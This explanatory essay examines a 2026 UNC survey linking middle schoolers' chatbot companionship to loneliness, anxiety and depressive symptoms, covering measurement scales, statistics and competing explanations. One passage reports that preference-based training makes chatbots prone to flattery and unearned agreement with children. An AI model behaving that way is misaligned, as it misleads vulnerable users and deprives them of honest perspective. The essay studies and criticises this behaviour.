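# The 2026 UNC Chapel Hill Survey on Middle Schoolers, Chatbot Companionship and Loneliness

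## Children's use of chatbots and how loneliness and distress are measured

AI chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language, and within a few years they have become a routine part of childhood in the United States. Children use them for homework, looking things up and fun, and some use them for emotional companionship, meaning company, comfort or friendship. In September 2026, researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) reported on a survey of more than 2,300 middle schoolers. One in five said they use AI for emotional companionship, and heavier AI use was associated with more social anxiety, depressive symptoms and loneliness. Chatbots may make children lonelier, or lonely children may seek out chatbots, and distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of the children, the products and the questionnaires.

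Middle school in the United States usually covers grades 6 to 8, when children are about 11 to 14. Almost half of children aged 9 to 12 have tried a chatbot, and by 13 the share is close to three in four, according to figures from the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026). Many of these children are below the minimum age for unsupervised use, which is often 13.

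These are also the years in which other children's opinions start to count for more than parents' do. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of developmental research and expert consultations, describes a turn away from caregivers and towards peers, along with a sharper sensitivity to social cues. The brain systems that respond to reward mature earlier than those that handle impulse control and planning, so a snub or a compliment can land hard on a child who is not yet good at putting it in proportion. The discomfort has a use. A joke that falls flat violates an expectation, and the mismatch prompts the child to revise it and try something else next time. (The worry that chatbots cost children social skills starts from this point.)

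### Two kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are designed for many tasks, while companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, are designed for friendship, romance or role-play. Companion apps' characters have names, personalities and memories, and many apps let the user customize everything from the voice to whether the character can flirt, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026).

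The distinction is based on what the makers intended, and children don't always use chatbots as intended. Neugnot-Cerioli writes, "A 'general chatbot' can become a companion in private." General-purpose chatbots also reach far more teenagers. In the US survey that the synthesis cites, 59 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT and 23 percent used Gemini. Teenagers report using chatbots mainly for information and schoolwork, according to *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026). But in a British survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, who also used ChatGPT most, 35 percent said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters since 25 November 2025. This makes middle schoolers more likely to look for company in a general-purpose chatbot.

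Either kind of chatbot can feel like company, partly because it replies at once, at any hour, and the reply fits what the child has just typed. When a chatbot also remembers what a user has told it and brings it up later, the conversations begin to feel like a shared history. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that appeared to come from teenagers, and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not protect the writers from guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. The study is suited to examining how such bonds form, but it can't measure how common they are, because the search favoured posts about attachment and distress and the researchers relied on a language model to guess the writers' ages.

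Chatbots also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, partly because of how they are trained. Developers show people alternative answers, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the system to produce more answers like those. People often prefer answers that flatter or reassure them, so this method leaves chatbots prone to excessive praise and unearned agreement, as Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research. A twelve-year-old who complains to a chatbot about a friend is less likely to hear the friend's side than one who complains to a classmate.

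### Scoring loneliness, anxiety and low mood

Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants, so researchers measure it by asking people how they feel rather than by counting their friends. A common short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions, one of which is "how often do you feel you lack companionship?", as *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* quotes it. The answers "hardly ever", "sometimes" and "often" score 1, 2 and 3, so totals range from 3 to 9. Some studies use only one question. In *Adolescent loneliness in the United States*, Otmar and Nagata (2026) used a single question with 6,067 Americans aged about 14 and found that 8.9 percent were often lonely and another 31.6 percent were sometimes lonely. Any large survey of middle schoolers will therefore include many lonely children, regardless of how they use chatbots.

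Social anxiety is the fear of being judged or rejected by others. The Social Anxiety Scale for Adolescents has 22 statements, such as "I worry that others don't like me", and the child rates how true each is from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("all the time"). Four of the statements, such as "I like to read", are fillers unrelated to anxiety, according to *The Core Social Fears Scale for Adolescents*.

Many studies of young people measure depressive symptoms with the Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire. *Depressive symptom networks in the UK general adolescent population* lists its 13 statements about the past two weeks, which include "I felt miserable or unhappy" and "I cried a lot". Each answer scores 0 for "not true", 1 for "sometimes" or 2 for "true", so totals range from 0 to 26. Researchers often treat 12 or more as a sign of possible depression, though *A comparative study of mental health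 and wellbeing in adopted children* notes that no cut-off applies everywhere.

A high score on any of these questionnaires is not a diagnosis, because they do not establish whether the symptoms disrupt a person's life, whether a physical illness explains them, or what the person's history is. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* makes this point about depression screening in general, and it also applies to anxiety. In *The Prevalence of Adolescent Social Fears and Social Anxiety Disorder*, Alves, Figueiredo and Vagos (2022) gave the social anxiety scale to 1,495 Portuguese pupils aged 15 to 18 and then interviewed 209 of the high scorers. A third of those interviewed did not have social anxiety disorder, but their average score was almost the same as that of the pupils who did (67.1 against 67.6), so the questionnaire could not distinguish which high scorers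 had the disorder.

A high score on a screening questionnaire is less likely to indicate a disorder where that disorder is uncommon. A validation study in Nepal, *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of Patient Health Questionnaire*, tested another depression questionnaire against clinical interviews. At ages 12 to 14, the questionnaire identified 93 percent of the depressed children and correctly classified 80 percent of the rest as not depressed, but only a third of the children above the cut-off had depression. In a group of 100 children of whom 10 are depressed, it would flag about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, so only 9 of the 27 flagged children would be depressed. The proportion is higher where depression is more common. In a Thai study of the longer Mood and Feelings Questionnaire, *Psychometric properties of the Thai Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (MFQ)*,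 31 of the 103 adolescents interviewed had major depression, including 30 of the 42 high scorers.

When a school survey links chatbot use to "more depressive symptoms", it means that some children circled higher numbers on the questionnaire. Most of those children may be far from having a clinical disorder, but the difference in symptoms can still matter to them.

### Correlations and odds ratios

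Surveys usually report the strength of a link in one of two ways. One is a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. For example, if five children use a chatbot for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours a week and score 4, 3, 6, 5 and 7 on the loneliness scale, the scores mostly rise with the hours but fall twice, and the correlation is 0.8. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites a similar correlation, 0.82, between the three-question loneliness scale and the full 20-question version.

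A correlation of 0.2 is much weaker. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 heavier-than-average users would be lonelier than average, compared with 44 of every 100 lighter users. Researchers can detect a link of that size with great confidence in a large survey, but it is too weak to show which child in a classroom is lonely.

An odds ratio compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, and a value of 1 means no difference. Suppose 20 of 100 lonely children use a chatbot for company, and 10 of 100 other children do. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the first group and 10 to 90, or about 0.11, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The lonely group has only twice as many users, so reading the odds ratio as "2.25 times as many" overstates the difference. The overstatement grows as the behaviour becomes more common. If 60 of 100 lonely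 children and 40 of 100 others used chatbots for company, the odds ratio would again be 2.25, but the lonely group would have only 1.5 times as many users.

### What each kind of study can establish

A cross-sectional survey measures each participant once, so it can show how common something is and whether two things go together, but not which came first. Most research on young people and chatbots is cross-sectional, as Nagata and colleagues stress, and so is the UNC survey.

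A longitudinal study measures the same people several times. With measurements in autumn and spring, researchers can test whether children who used chatbots more in autumn were lonelier by spring than their autumn loneliness would predict, and then run the same test in the other direction. This shows the order of events better than a single survey does, but it doesn't establish the cause. For example, if bullying that begins in October leads a child to use a chatbot within days and damages the child's friendships over months, the data will show chatbot use coming before loneliness even though it didn't cause it.

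A randomised experiment deals with that problem by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. Lonely, bullied and contented children are then split roughly equally between the groups, so a later difference that is larger than chance would explain comes from the chatbot. But experiments are less realistic than everyday use. They tend to be short, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on humanlike chatbots, describes large or long-term evidence as rare. It would also be hard to justify assigning twelve-year-olds to months of artificial friendship to see whether it hurts them. Such an experiment also tests only what chatbots do to people, not whether loneliness drives children to use them.

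### Three explanations for the link

Researchers have mostly framed the question as a choice between two explanations they had already applied to earlier digital media. The compensation explanation is that children who are already lonely or anxious turn to chatbots because a chatbot offers conversation without the risk of rejection. This explains why children might use chatbots, but leaves open whether chatbots help them. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* sets out a more hopeful version, in which the support makes up for some of what users lack, so their loneliness should fall afterwards.

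The displacement explanation is that causation runs the other way, and children become lonelier or more anxious because time with chatbots replaces time with people. This explanation requires evidence that chatbot use reduces time with people, which its supporters don't always provide. Nagata, Memon and colleagues suggest in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* that chatbots may instead replace time spent scrolling through depressing news and posts, in which case the change might do some good.

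Another possible explanation is that a third factor raises both chatbot use and distress. Bullying is an obvious candidate, since it causes distress on its own. In a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health, those who reported being bullied were 3.6 times more likely to be among the heaviest emotional users of AI, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. Age is also an important candidate in middle school. Chatbot use rises steeply up to 13, and mental disorders most often begin at around 14, so a survey that pooled sixth-graders with eighth-graders could find a link between chatbot use and distress even if neither affected the other. Researchers can easily adjust for age, but family trouble is harder to adjust for because they must have asked about it.

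All three explanations predict that a cross-sectional survey will show lonelier children using chatbots more. Their predictions differ for other kinds of study.

| Explanation | If researchers follow the same children | If chance decides who gets a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Loneliness in autumn predicts more chatbot use by spring | No extra loneliness, and perhaps some relief |
| Displacement | Chatbot use in autumn predicts more loneliness by spring, with less time spent with people in between | More loneliness in the chatbot group |
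| Common cause | Use and loneliness rise together, and the link shrinks or vanishes once researchers account for the third factor | No effect on loneliness |

Even a cross-sectional survey can help distinguish displacement from compensation by asking what children use the chatbot for. An hour of algebra help takes as much time as an hour of consolation, so if lost time alone explained the link with loneliness, both uses should be associated with it. Under compensation, the link should appear mainly for companionship. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of Chinese college students in which depression was associated with using conversational AI for companionship but not for learning. This is evidence against the simplest form of displacement, in which only lost time matters, but a chatbot could still take over a friend's role while using very little time.

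Both explanations could be true. A lonely child might turn to a chatbot, see less of other children as a result, and become lonelier. Nagata and colleagues think that influence in both directions is plausible. If so, a longitudinal study should find that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other, and the useful question would be which effect is larger.

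## What the UNC survey found

A fifth of the more than 2,300 middle schoolers in the UNC survey, or roughly 460 children, said they use AI for emotional companionship. Across the whole group, pupils who used AI more tended to score higher for social anxiety, depressive symptoms and loneliness. Neither finding shows that a fifth of middle schoolers have befriended a chatbot and become lonely, because the pupils who use AI for companionship may not be the ones with higher distress scores.

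The headline findings don't include the authors' names, when and where the pupils answered, how the researchers recruited them, or what share of the invited children took part. Nor do they give the wording of the questions about AI, the scales for distress, the size of the links, or any adjustment for age and other differences between pupils. These details determine how far the findings apply to middle schoolers elsewhere, and it is possible to work out how much several of them could matter.

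Several UNC researchers were already studying children and AI before the survey. Some worked at the university's Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development, but the university's name on the survey does not establish that the centre ran it. Eva Telzer, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, was leading multiple studies on the subject and had found children as young as 8 using generative AI, according to CBS News. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the Winston Center, expected the consequences to depend on why a child uses a chatbot. In UNC-Chapel Hill's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI*, which predates the survey, she suspected that pupils who feel lonely at school and turn to a chatbot for friendship or romance would fare worse than pupils who use one to learn or explore an interest. A link between distress and AI use in general would not test this prediction,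 because it is about companionship.

### What one in five could mean

"Emotional companionship" could cover a girl who once asked ChatGPT whether her best friend was angry with her, or a boy who tells a chatbot about his day every night. The Wall Street Journal's story of Madelyn, a twelve-year-old with a chatbot friend, describes the second kind of use, but friendships like hers may make up only a small part of the 460. How small depends largely on whether students were asked if they had ever done this, had done it in the past month, or did it regularly.

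A much larger Canadian survey found almost the same percentage. uOttawa, the University of Ottawa's news service, reported that about 21 percent of 39,761 Ontario students had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. That figure could include students who only asked for advice, such as how to apologise to a sister, which is different from keeping company with a chatbot. The Ontario students were also in grades 4 to 12, so many were well past middle school. Together, the surveys make it plausible that some kind of emotional use is common, but neither can confirm the other's exact figure.

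Hopelab, an organisation that works on young people's mental health, commissioned a Winston Center team to review the peer-reviewed studies of adolescent AI use published from 2020 to 2025. The team found 82 studies, fewer than 15 percent of which dealt with mental health. Researchers across the field used different definitions and tools, so their results could not be properly compared or combined.

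Percentages can also have different bases. The UNC figure is a share of all the pupils surveyed, whereas Surgo Health's "emotionally entangled superusers" were 9 percent of the young people who use AI, as MindSite News reported. If two-thirds of the UNC pupils used chatbots, close to the share Chatterjee reported for teens and tweens, the same 460 children would be 30 percent of the users. An article could accurately report either 20 percent of pupils or 30 percent of users, and the two figures would give readers rather different impressions.

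The companionship figure looks high compared with UNC's own earlier numbers. In Maheux's pilot data, 20 percent of 10- to 12-year-olds and 42 percent of 13- to 14-year-olds used generative AI for any purpose. If those shares still held, most of the younger users would need to be using it for companionship to bring the total near one in five. But the pilot data covered only personal mobile devices, and Maheux thought the true shares were probably higher because children also use computers and shared devices. Children could report that use in a survey. Use may also have grown since the pilot.

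### How far off the figure could be

If UNC had drawn 2,300 pupils at random from all the middle schoolers in the country, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of pupils. The true share should fall within this margin of the survey's result in 95 out of 100 such surveys. For a share of 20 percent, the margin is 1.6 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between about 18 and 22 percent.

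Researchers rarely sample children that way. They usually recruit schools and survey the pupils in them, and pupils at the same school resemble each other. They share teachers and phone rules, and if a few popular eighth-graders start confiding in a chatbot, others may copy them. The 230th pupil from one school therefore adds less information than the first pupil from a new school.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which is the fraction of the total variation among pupils that comes from differences between schools. Even a value of 0.02 means that, with an average of 20 percent, the true share would fall between roughly 14 and 26 percent in only about two-thirds of schools. To allow for this variation, researchers multiply the margin of error by √(1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.02), where *m* is the number of pupils per school. If 230 pupils came from each of ten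 schools, the multiplier would be about 2.4 and the margin would grow from 1.6 to 3.9 points.

The table applies the same formula to a few designs. All the school figures are assumed, including the intraclass correlation of 0.02.

| Assumed design | Pupils | Margin of error around 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils drawn at random | 2,300 | 1.6 points |
| 50 schools with 46 pupils each | 2,300 | 2.3 points |
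| 10 schools with 230 pupils each | 2,300 | 3.9 points |
| 10 schools with 460 pupils each | 4,600 | 3.7 points |

Doubling the number of pupils in the same ten schools barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 2,300 over fifty schools reduces it a great deal. Even 3.9 points is slightly optimistic, because ten schools are too few to show reliably how much schools differ. The usual correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, which raises the margin to about 4.5 points. The precision of UNC's figure would therefore depend more on the number of schools than on the number of children.

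None of these margins covers the possibility that the schools and children who took part differ from those who didn't. Schools already worried about chatbots may be more likely to join a study about them. Within a school, some parents refuse permission and some pupils are absent. Suppose 60 percent of the invited pupils answered, and 20 percent of those used AI for companionship. If the rate among the missing pupils was 10 percent, the true share would be 16 percent; if it was 30 percent, the true share would be 24 percent. Surveying more children would not reduce this error if the response rate stayed the same.

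However, only a very bad sample would show one in five if the true figure were one in fifty. A parent or head teacher who wants to know whether this happens in ordinary classrooms would reach much the same answer at 16 percent as at 24 percent. The exact number matters more to anyone who wants to compare UNC's pupils with another group or find out whether chatbot companionship is growing.

### What counts as heavier AI use

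Read literally, the survey links distress to heavier AI use in general. "Heavier" could mean more hours, more days a week, or a wider range of uses, and each of these measures would include a lot of homework. It is unclear from the headline wording whether the researchers also tested companionship separately. Without a separate test, a link between distress and one kind of use can easily look like a link with all of them.

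Suppose a hypothetical school district has 2,300 pupils, of whom 460 use AI for companionship. Half of those 460 are heavy users of AI overall, compared with a quarter of the other 1,840. Forty percent of the companionship users are often lonely, compared with 20 percent of the others, and within each group the amount of use makes no difference to loneliness. Of the 690 heavy users, 184 are then often lonely, or 27 percent, compared with 368 of the 1,610 lighter users, or 23 percent. The rate is higher among heavy users because more of them use AI for companionship, and not because of the extra hours they spend on work such as algebra.

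The reverse confusion is also possible. If loneliness went with heavy use of any kind, companionship users would be lonelier on average just because more of them are heavy users. Researchers who have recorded both purpose and time can separate the two possibilities by comparing companionship users with other pupils who spend as long on AI.

Other researchers have found links between depression and AI use in general. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people, a tenth of whom used generative AI every day. These daily users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than the others, and the link was stronger among younger users. The difference is modest, since if 20 of every 100 other adults had depression at that level, about 25 of every 100 daily users would.

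Overall AI use is an imprecise measure, though, if different kinds of use have opposite links with distress. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which using generative AI for emotional or social support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning and exploration was associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness. If middle schoolers are similar, using AI for homework would weaken the overall link with distress, and the figure for "heavier AI use" would understate the link for companionship. The same study found that young men who used AI for support were lonelier, but young women were not. A single figure for all pupils could hide a similar difference between boys and girls.

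The UNC result may be a diluted version of a stronger link between chatbot companionship and distress, as Maheux's prediction would suggest. Or AI use in general, including for homework, may go with distress at this age, in which case chatbot friendship wouldn't explain the result. The first reading seems more likely given studies of adults and students, but twelve-year-olds may use AI quite differently.

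### How strong the link might be

The headline finding gives the direction of the link but not its size, which could be very small. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. In a random sample of 2,300, any correlation above about 0.04 meets that standard. Recruiting through schools raises this threshold only slightly here, because most of the comparison is between children at the same school.

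A correlation of 0.10 would pass easily. Squaring it shows that 1 percent of the variation in loneliness would be associated with AI use. About 53 of every 100 heavier-than-average users would be lonelier than average, compared with 47 of every 100 lighter users. The contrast is somewhat larger at the extremes. Among the tenth of pupils who use AI most, about 13 in 100 would belong to the loneliest tenth, compared with the 10 in 100 expected if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.30, it would be about 22 in 100, which might be reason enough for a school counsellor to check on heavy users.

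A weak average link doesn't rule out serious trouble for a few children. If 23 of the 2,300 pupils were a full standard deviation (a typical distance from the average score) lonelier than everyone else, and AI use had no link with loneliness among the rest, the correlation between belonging to that group and being lonely would also be about 0.10. A slight difference spread over the whole school could produce the same correlation, so it would help to see separate results for the heaviest users.

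The links between AI use and social anxiety, depressive symptoms and loneliness could be one result that the researchers measured in three ways, because these kinds of distress overlap a great deal. A child who feels left out is often miserable as well. Suppose that AI use correlates at 0.10 with loneliness, that loneliness correlates at 0.60 with depressive symptoms, and that AI use is not otherwise connected with depressive symptoms. The overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.06 between AI use and depressive symptoms, which would still be statistically significant in a random sample this large.

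Questionnaires can also inflate such links, because some children choose high answers whatever the question and would appear to be both heavy users and very distressed. Others misjudge how long they spend on things, which usually weakens a correlation. Phone records, which UNC researchers have also used, avoid both problems when measuring time on a child's own phone.

### Testing the result against the three explanations

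The correlation in the UNC survey can be described as "heavier AI users are lonelier" or "lonelier children use AI more". The first wording makes AI use sound like the cause of loneliness, and the second makes it sound like a symptom. Headlines about other research on young people and AI lean both ways. The Ontario survey was reported under the headline "AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress", while ASU News covered an Arizona State University study under the headline *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

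The compensation explanation fits the finding well. Scholastic Upfront, a news magazine for schools, reports that some teenagers, especially shy or socially anxious ones, use AI companions to practise conversation. For them the anxiety comes first, and using a chatbot may be a fairly sensible way of dealing with it. But the finding is about AI use in general, so it can't show whether anxiety is linked mainly to companionship, as the compensation explanation predicts.

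The displacement explanation also fits, and it can account for a link with homework. In the Arizona State research, Ha and colleagues use the term "relational displacement" for cases in which adolescents talk to AI instead of other people. ASU News reports that the young participants' examples included asking AI for homework help when they could have asked a classmate. A question about fractions gives a child a reason to message someone, and some friendships begin that way. If children often take such questions to AI instead, even purely educational use could leave them with less company.

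That complicates the comparison between homework and companionship. Even if loneliness were linked to both uses, this would not prove that AI displaces time with friends, because busy, unhappy or unsupervised children might use AI more for everything. It would be more useful to know how much time the pupils spent with friends. If heavy users in the UNC survey saw their friends as much as light users did, that would count against displacement. If they saw them less, displacement would remain possible, but lonely children see less of their friends anyway. A stated preference for chatbots over other children would also fit either explanation.

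Many factors could be a common cause. MindSite News lists bullying, discrimination, limited family or community support and financial strain among the circumstances that make young people more likely to rely on AI for emotional or social support. Age is another possible cause in this survey, because the share using AI was twice as high among the older children as among the younger ones in UNC's pilot data.

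A hypothetical example shows how much a factor like bullying could explain. Suppose that AI has no effect on anyone and that 20 percent of pupils are bullied. Suppose also that 40 percent of bullied pupils are heavy AI users and 50 percent are lonely, while both figures are 20 percent for other pupils. Then 30 percent of heavy users would be lonely, compared with 25 percent of lighter users. The correlation between heavy use and loneliness would be about 0.05, enough to be statistically significant in a random sample of 2,300.

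Bullying alone would be unlikely to explain a much stronger link. To produce a correlation of 0.30 by itself, a third factor would have to correlate at about 0.55 with both AI use and loneliness, and few things in a child's life are so closely tied to both. Several factors together could still produce it. The size of the link is therefore the most useful missing detail for judging the common-cause explanation. Ordinary differences between children's lives could easily account for a correlation of 0.05, but critics would need to show which differences they had in mind if it were 0.30. The next most useful detail would be whether the link shrank when the researchers compared children of the same age with similar home lives and experiences of bullying.

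The UNC result gives no reason to prefer displacement over the other two explanations. It does make it harder to argue that AI use at this age has no connection with distress, although that depends on how well the sample represents other children.

Surveying the same pupils again would help to show whether loneliness or chatbot companionship came first. Before the survey, UNC-Chapel Hill reported that Maheux's team was launching a longitudinal study of how digital risks affect different children. The result could depend on how loneliness is measured. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but on a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only that feeling less connected predicted greater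 chatbot use.

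## A twelve-year-old's chatbot friendship and the argument about social skills

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal told the story of Madelyn, a twelve-year-old who had made friends with a chatbot. A close look at one child can reveal things a questionnaire misses, such as what she tells a chatbot but wouldn't tell a classmate. One case is also enough to show that a twelve-year-old can think of a chatbot as a friend.

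One child's story can't establish how many middle schoolers have close friendships with chatbots. The United States has more than 10 million middle schoolers, so if only one in 1,000 had such a friendship, a reporter would still have more than 10,000 children to choose from. Reporters also have good reason to choose a striking case over a child who tried Character.AI twice and got bored. WORLD's *My chatbot companion* describes a seventh grader who talked to chatbots more than to other children or family.

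Harm is even harder to judge from a single case. If a girl with a chatbot friend has a lonely year, her parents can't know how that year would have gone without the chatbot. They may be right that it made things worse, but they could feel just as sure if her loneliness had come first.

Older users have described the appeal of chatbots. "When you're talking to AI, you are always right," Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old from Arkansas, said in Fortune (2025). Nair had liked this but wanted to step back from AI before starting college. Scholastic Upfront's *Is A.I. Really Your Friend?* opens with MJ Cocking, a lonely 20-year-old student who logged in to Character.AI to talk to an AI version of Donatello, one of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Cocking is autistic, finds groups overstimulating and had been struggling socially at college. Her social difficulties seem to have begun before she used the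 chatbot, as the compensation explanation predicts.

### Preferring a chatbot to other children

The UNC researchers also commented on middle schoolers preferring chatbots to their peers. This preference could mean very little. A boy may prefer to ask a chatbot whether his voice sounds strange and still want to have lunch with his friends. It would be more worrying if he no longer wanted to eat with them.

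Jacobs's *When a kid's BFF is a bot* describes a survey in which 15 percent of children said they would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person. But a quarter of the vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to. Those children aren't choosing a chatbot over a friend, and they might quickly stop using it if they made a friend.

In 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. Madelyn would have been too young to take part. Nearly three-quarters had used an AI companion at least once, but most still preferred human company, according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). Fortune reported that 31 percent found talking to an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking to real friends.

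Most young people with an AI companion also have friends. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that about 93 percent of young people in a Gallup survey had a strong in-person friendship and 33 percent had an AI companion. If both figures are shares of the same group, at most about 7 percent had an AI companion but no strong friendship. That leaves at least 26 percent with both, or nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. These figures don't rule out that they see their friends less than they used to.

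Children may not choose what they say they prefer. In Sweden, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University gave 21 questions to children aged six and eight and let them decide whether their mother or father or ChatGPT should answer each one. The parent waited in a nearby room with a phone, and ChatGPT spoke through an iPad. For questions about other people's moods and motives, the children chose ChatGPT more often than their parent, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). This is a little surprising, because a parent knows the people in a child's life and ChatGPT doesn't. But a talking iPad may be more exciting than a parent, and the researchers didn't offer the children a friend to ask.

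A child's preference for chatbots may also depend more on how the child gets on with people than on what the chatbot does. Kim (2025) found that 11- to 15-year-olds who preferred a friend-like chatbot had poorer relationships with their peers and families. Lee, of the Rithm Project, an organisation that studies young people's relationships, thinks that caution among teenagers makes AI attractive. According to The 74, a girl told Lee that people go to prom to look cute, take a picture for Instagram, eat and leave. Lee concluded that young people turn to AI, which affirms them, because they don't feel free to be themselves with one another. If so, taking away the chatbot would not make them feel freer.

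### How chatbots could cost children social skills

Jacobs reports that Russell Shaw, the head of Georgetown Day School in Washington, argues in The Atlantic that friendships between people teach children to resolve conflicts. Friends disagree, get tired and take offence, so a child has to notice when a friend has had enough of a joke, apologise when she has gone too far, and sometimes hold out for her own choice of film. She gets better at these things by doing them, often badly at first.

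Making up after a quarrel may be the hardest of these skills. In the UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*, a researcher recalls a high school student who didn't know how to approach a friend after an argument. The group chat went silent, although she knew her friends were still talking. A girl in that position has to decide whom to speak to first and what to say, with a real chance of making things worse.

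Chatbots remove most of this difficulty. Scientific American observes that an AI companion is never angry on the school bus because its mother made it wear a sweater. It won't drop a child for someone more popular, so a child can't learn from it how to cope with being dropped. Dr. Ice, a clinician interviewed by the Child Mind Institute, says that a chatbot offers something like friendship without the risk of rejection or awkwardness, which especially appeals to adolescents because so many are socially anxious.

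On this argument, children who struggle with their peers are also the most likely to choose a chatbot, because they have the most to gain from company without friction. They then get less practice with other children and fall further behind, which makes the chatbot still more attractive. It would also follow that the same daily use that might not harm a confident, popular child at all could set a shy classmate back a lot.

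Shy children have long used books and video games to avoid other people, but a chatbot may also satisfy some of their wish for company. Because loneliness is unpleasant, it can push a child to try again with other children. A chatbot that relieved the loneliness without providing social practice would weaken that push. Maheux, the UNC psychologist, raises a similar possibility in Scholastic Upfront, saying that chatbots may bring relief in the short term but more loneliness later.

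A circle of this kind can level off. Suppose a girl gives up one hour a week with friends to talk to a chatbot. The lost practice makes her friends harder to be with, so she drops another half an hour, then a further quarter of an hour, and her losses add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 hours a week. In general, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) hours, where *r* is the extra time lost for each hour lost in the previous step and is below 1. She loses about 1.1 hours if *r* is 0.1, but 10 hours if *r* is 0.9, which may be most of the time she spends with friends. Without an estimate of *r*, people who agree on every step of the argument can still disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter.

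The argument about social skills also depends on chatbot time replacing time with friends. If a boy talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening and would otherwise have spent a fifth of that time with friends, he loses 42 minutes a week with them. He loses none if he would have spent the whole half hour watching videos in his bedroom.

### The Arizona State commentary

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues published a fuller version of the argument in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health in June 2026. Two of the co-authors, Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega, are high school students aged 16 and 17. The argument concerns skills such as managing emotions, resolving conflicts, seeing another person's point of view and setting boundaries. According to ASU News, adolescents typically develop these in emotionally charged moments with friends, family and romantic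 partners.

Relational displacement, the first of two risks the commentary describes, resembles the argument above. Adolescents who take a problem to AI may avoid a difficult conversation with the person concerned. One example from the young participants was asking a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner. Little time is lost in such a case, but the adolescent may have missed a useful conversation with the partner. Measuring hours with friends could therefore miss much of the harm, if there is any.

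Ha and colleagues call the other risk "maladaptive relational learning", in which adolescents pick up unrealistic expectations of other people. A boy who confides in a chatbot for ten minutes each night may still see his friends as often as before. But if he gets used to instant replies that take his side, he may start to expect the same from a girlfriend, and feel rejected when she is busy or disagrees with him. Ha and colleagues suggest that these expectations could leave young people more vulnerable over time to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

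This second risk arises only if children carry their expectations of chatbots over to people, which they may not do. Most children learn early that a grandmother forgives things a classmate won't. They could likewise learn that people are often less agreeable than chatbots. But a chatbot's replies read much like a friend's messages and arrive on the same phone, so children may find it harder to keep separate expectations for chatbots and friends than for grandmothers and classmates.

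The Lancet article is a commentary in which Ha and colleagues drew on earlier research and on what teenagers told them. They didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot or test whether users' social skills declined. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that Maheux has named much the same dangers: lost interaction with people and unrealistic expectations from agreeable replies. She adds that the long-term effects are not yet clear. The agreement between the two teams makes the concern more credible, but it adds little evidence that the harm occurs, because both are reasoning from similar ideas about adolescence.

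### Rehearsal and refuge

A child can also use a chatbot to prepare for conversations with other people. In Common Sense Media's survey, about a fifth of the teenagers who used AI companions practised conversation with them, according to Education Week (2025). In the same survey, 39 percent of users said they had put something they had practised with a companion to use in real life. Since nearly three-quarters of the teenagers had used a companion, that is a little over a quarter of everyone surveyed.

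These are teenagers' own accounts, and they are encouraging but limited. A girl who works out an opening line with a chatbot and then uses it at a party has applied her practice to a real conversation. But she might have spoken to the same person anyway, and nobody asked that person how the conversation went. Common Sense Media also had no comparison group of similar teenagers who had practised with a sibling or hadn't practised at all.

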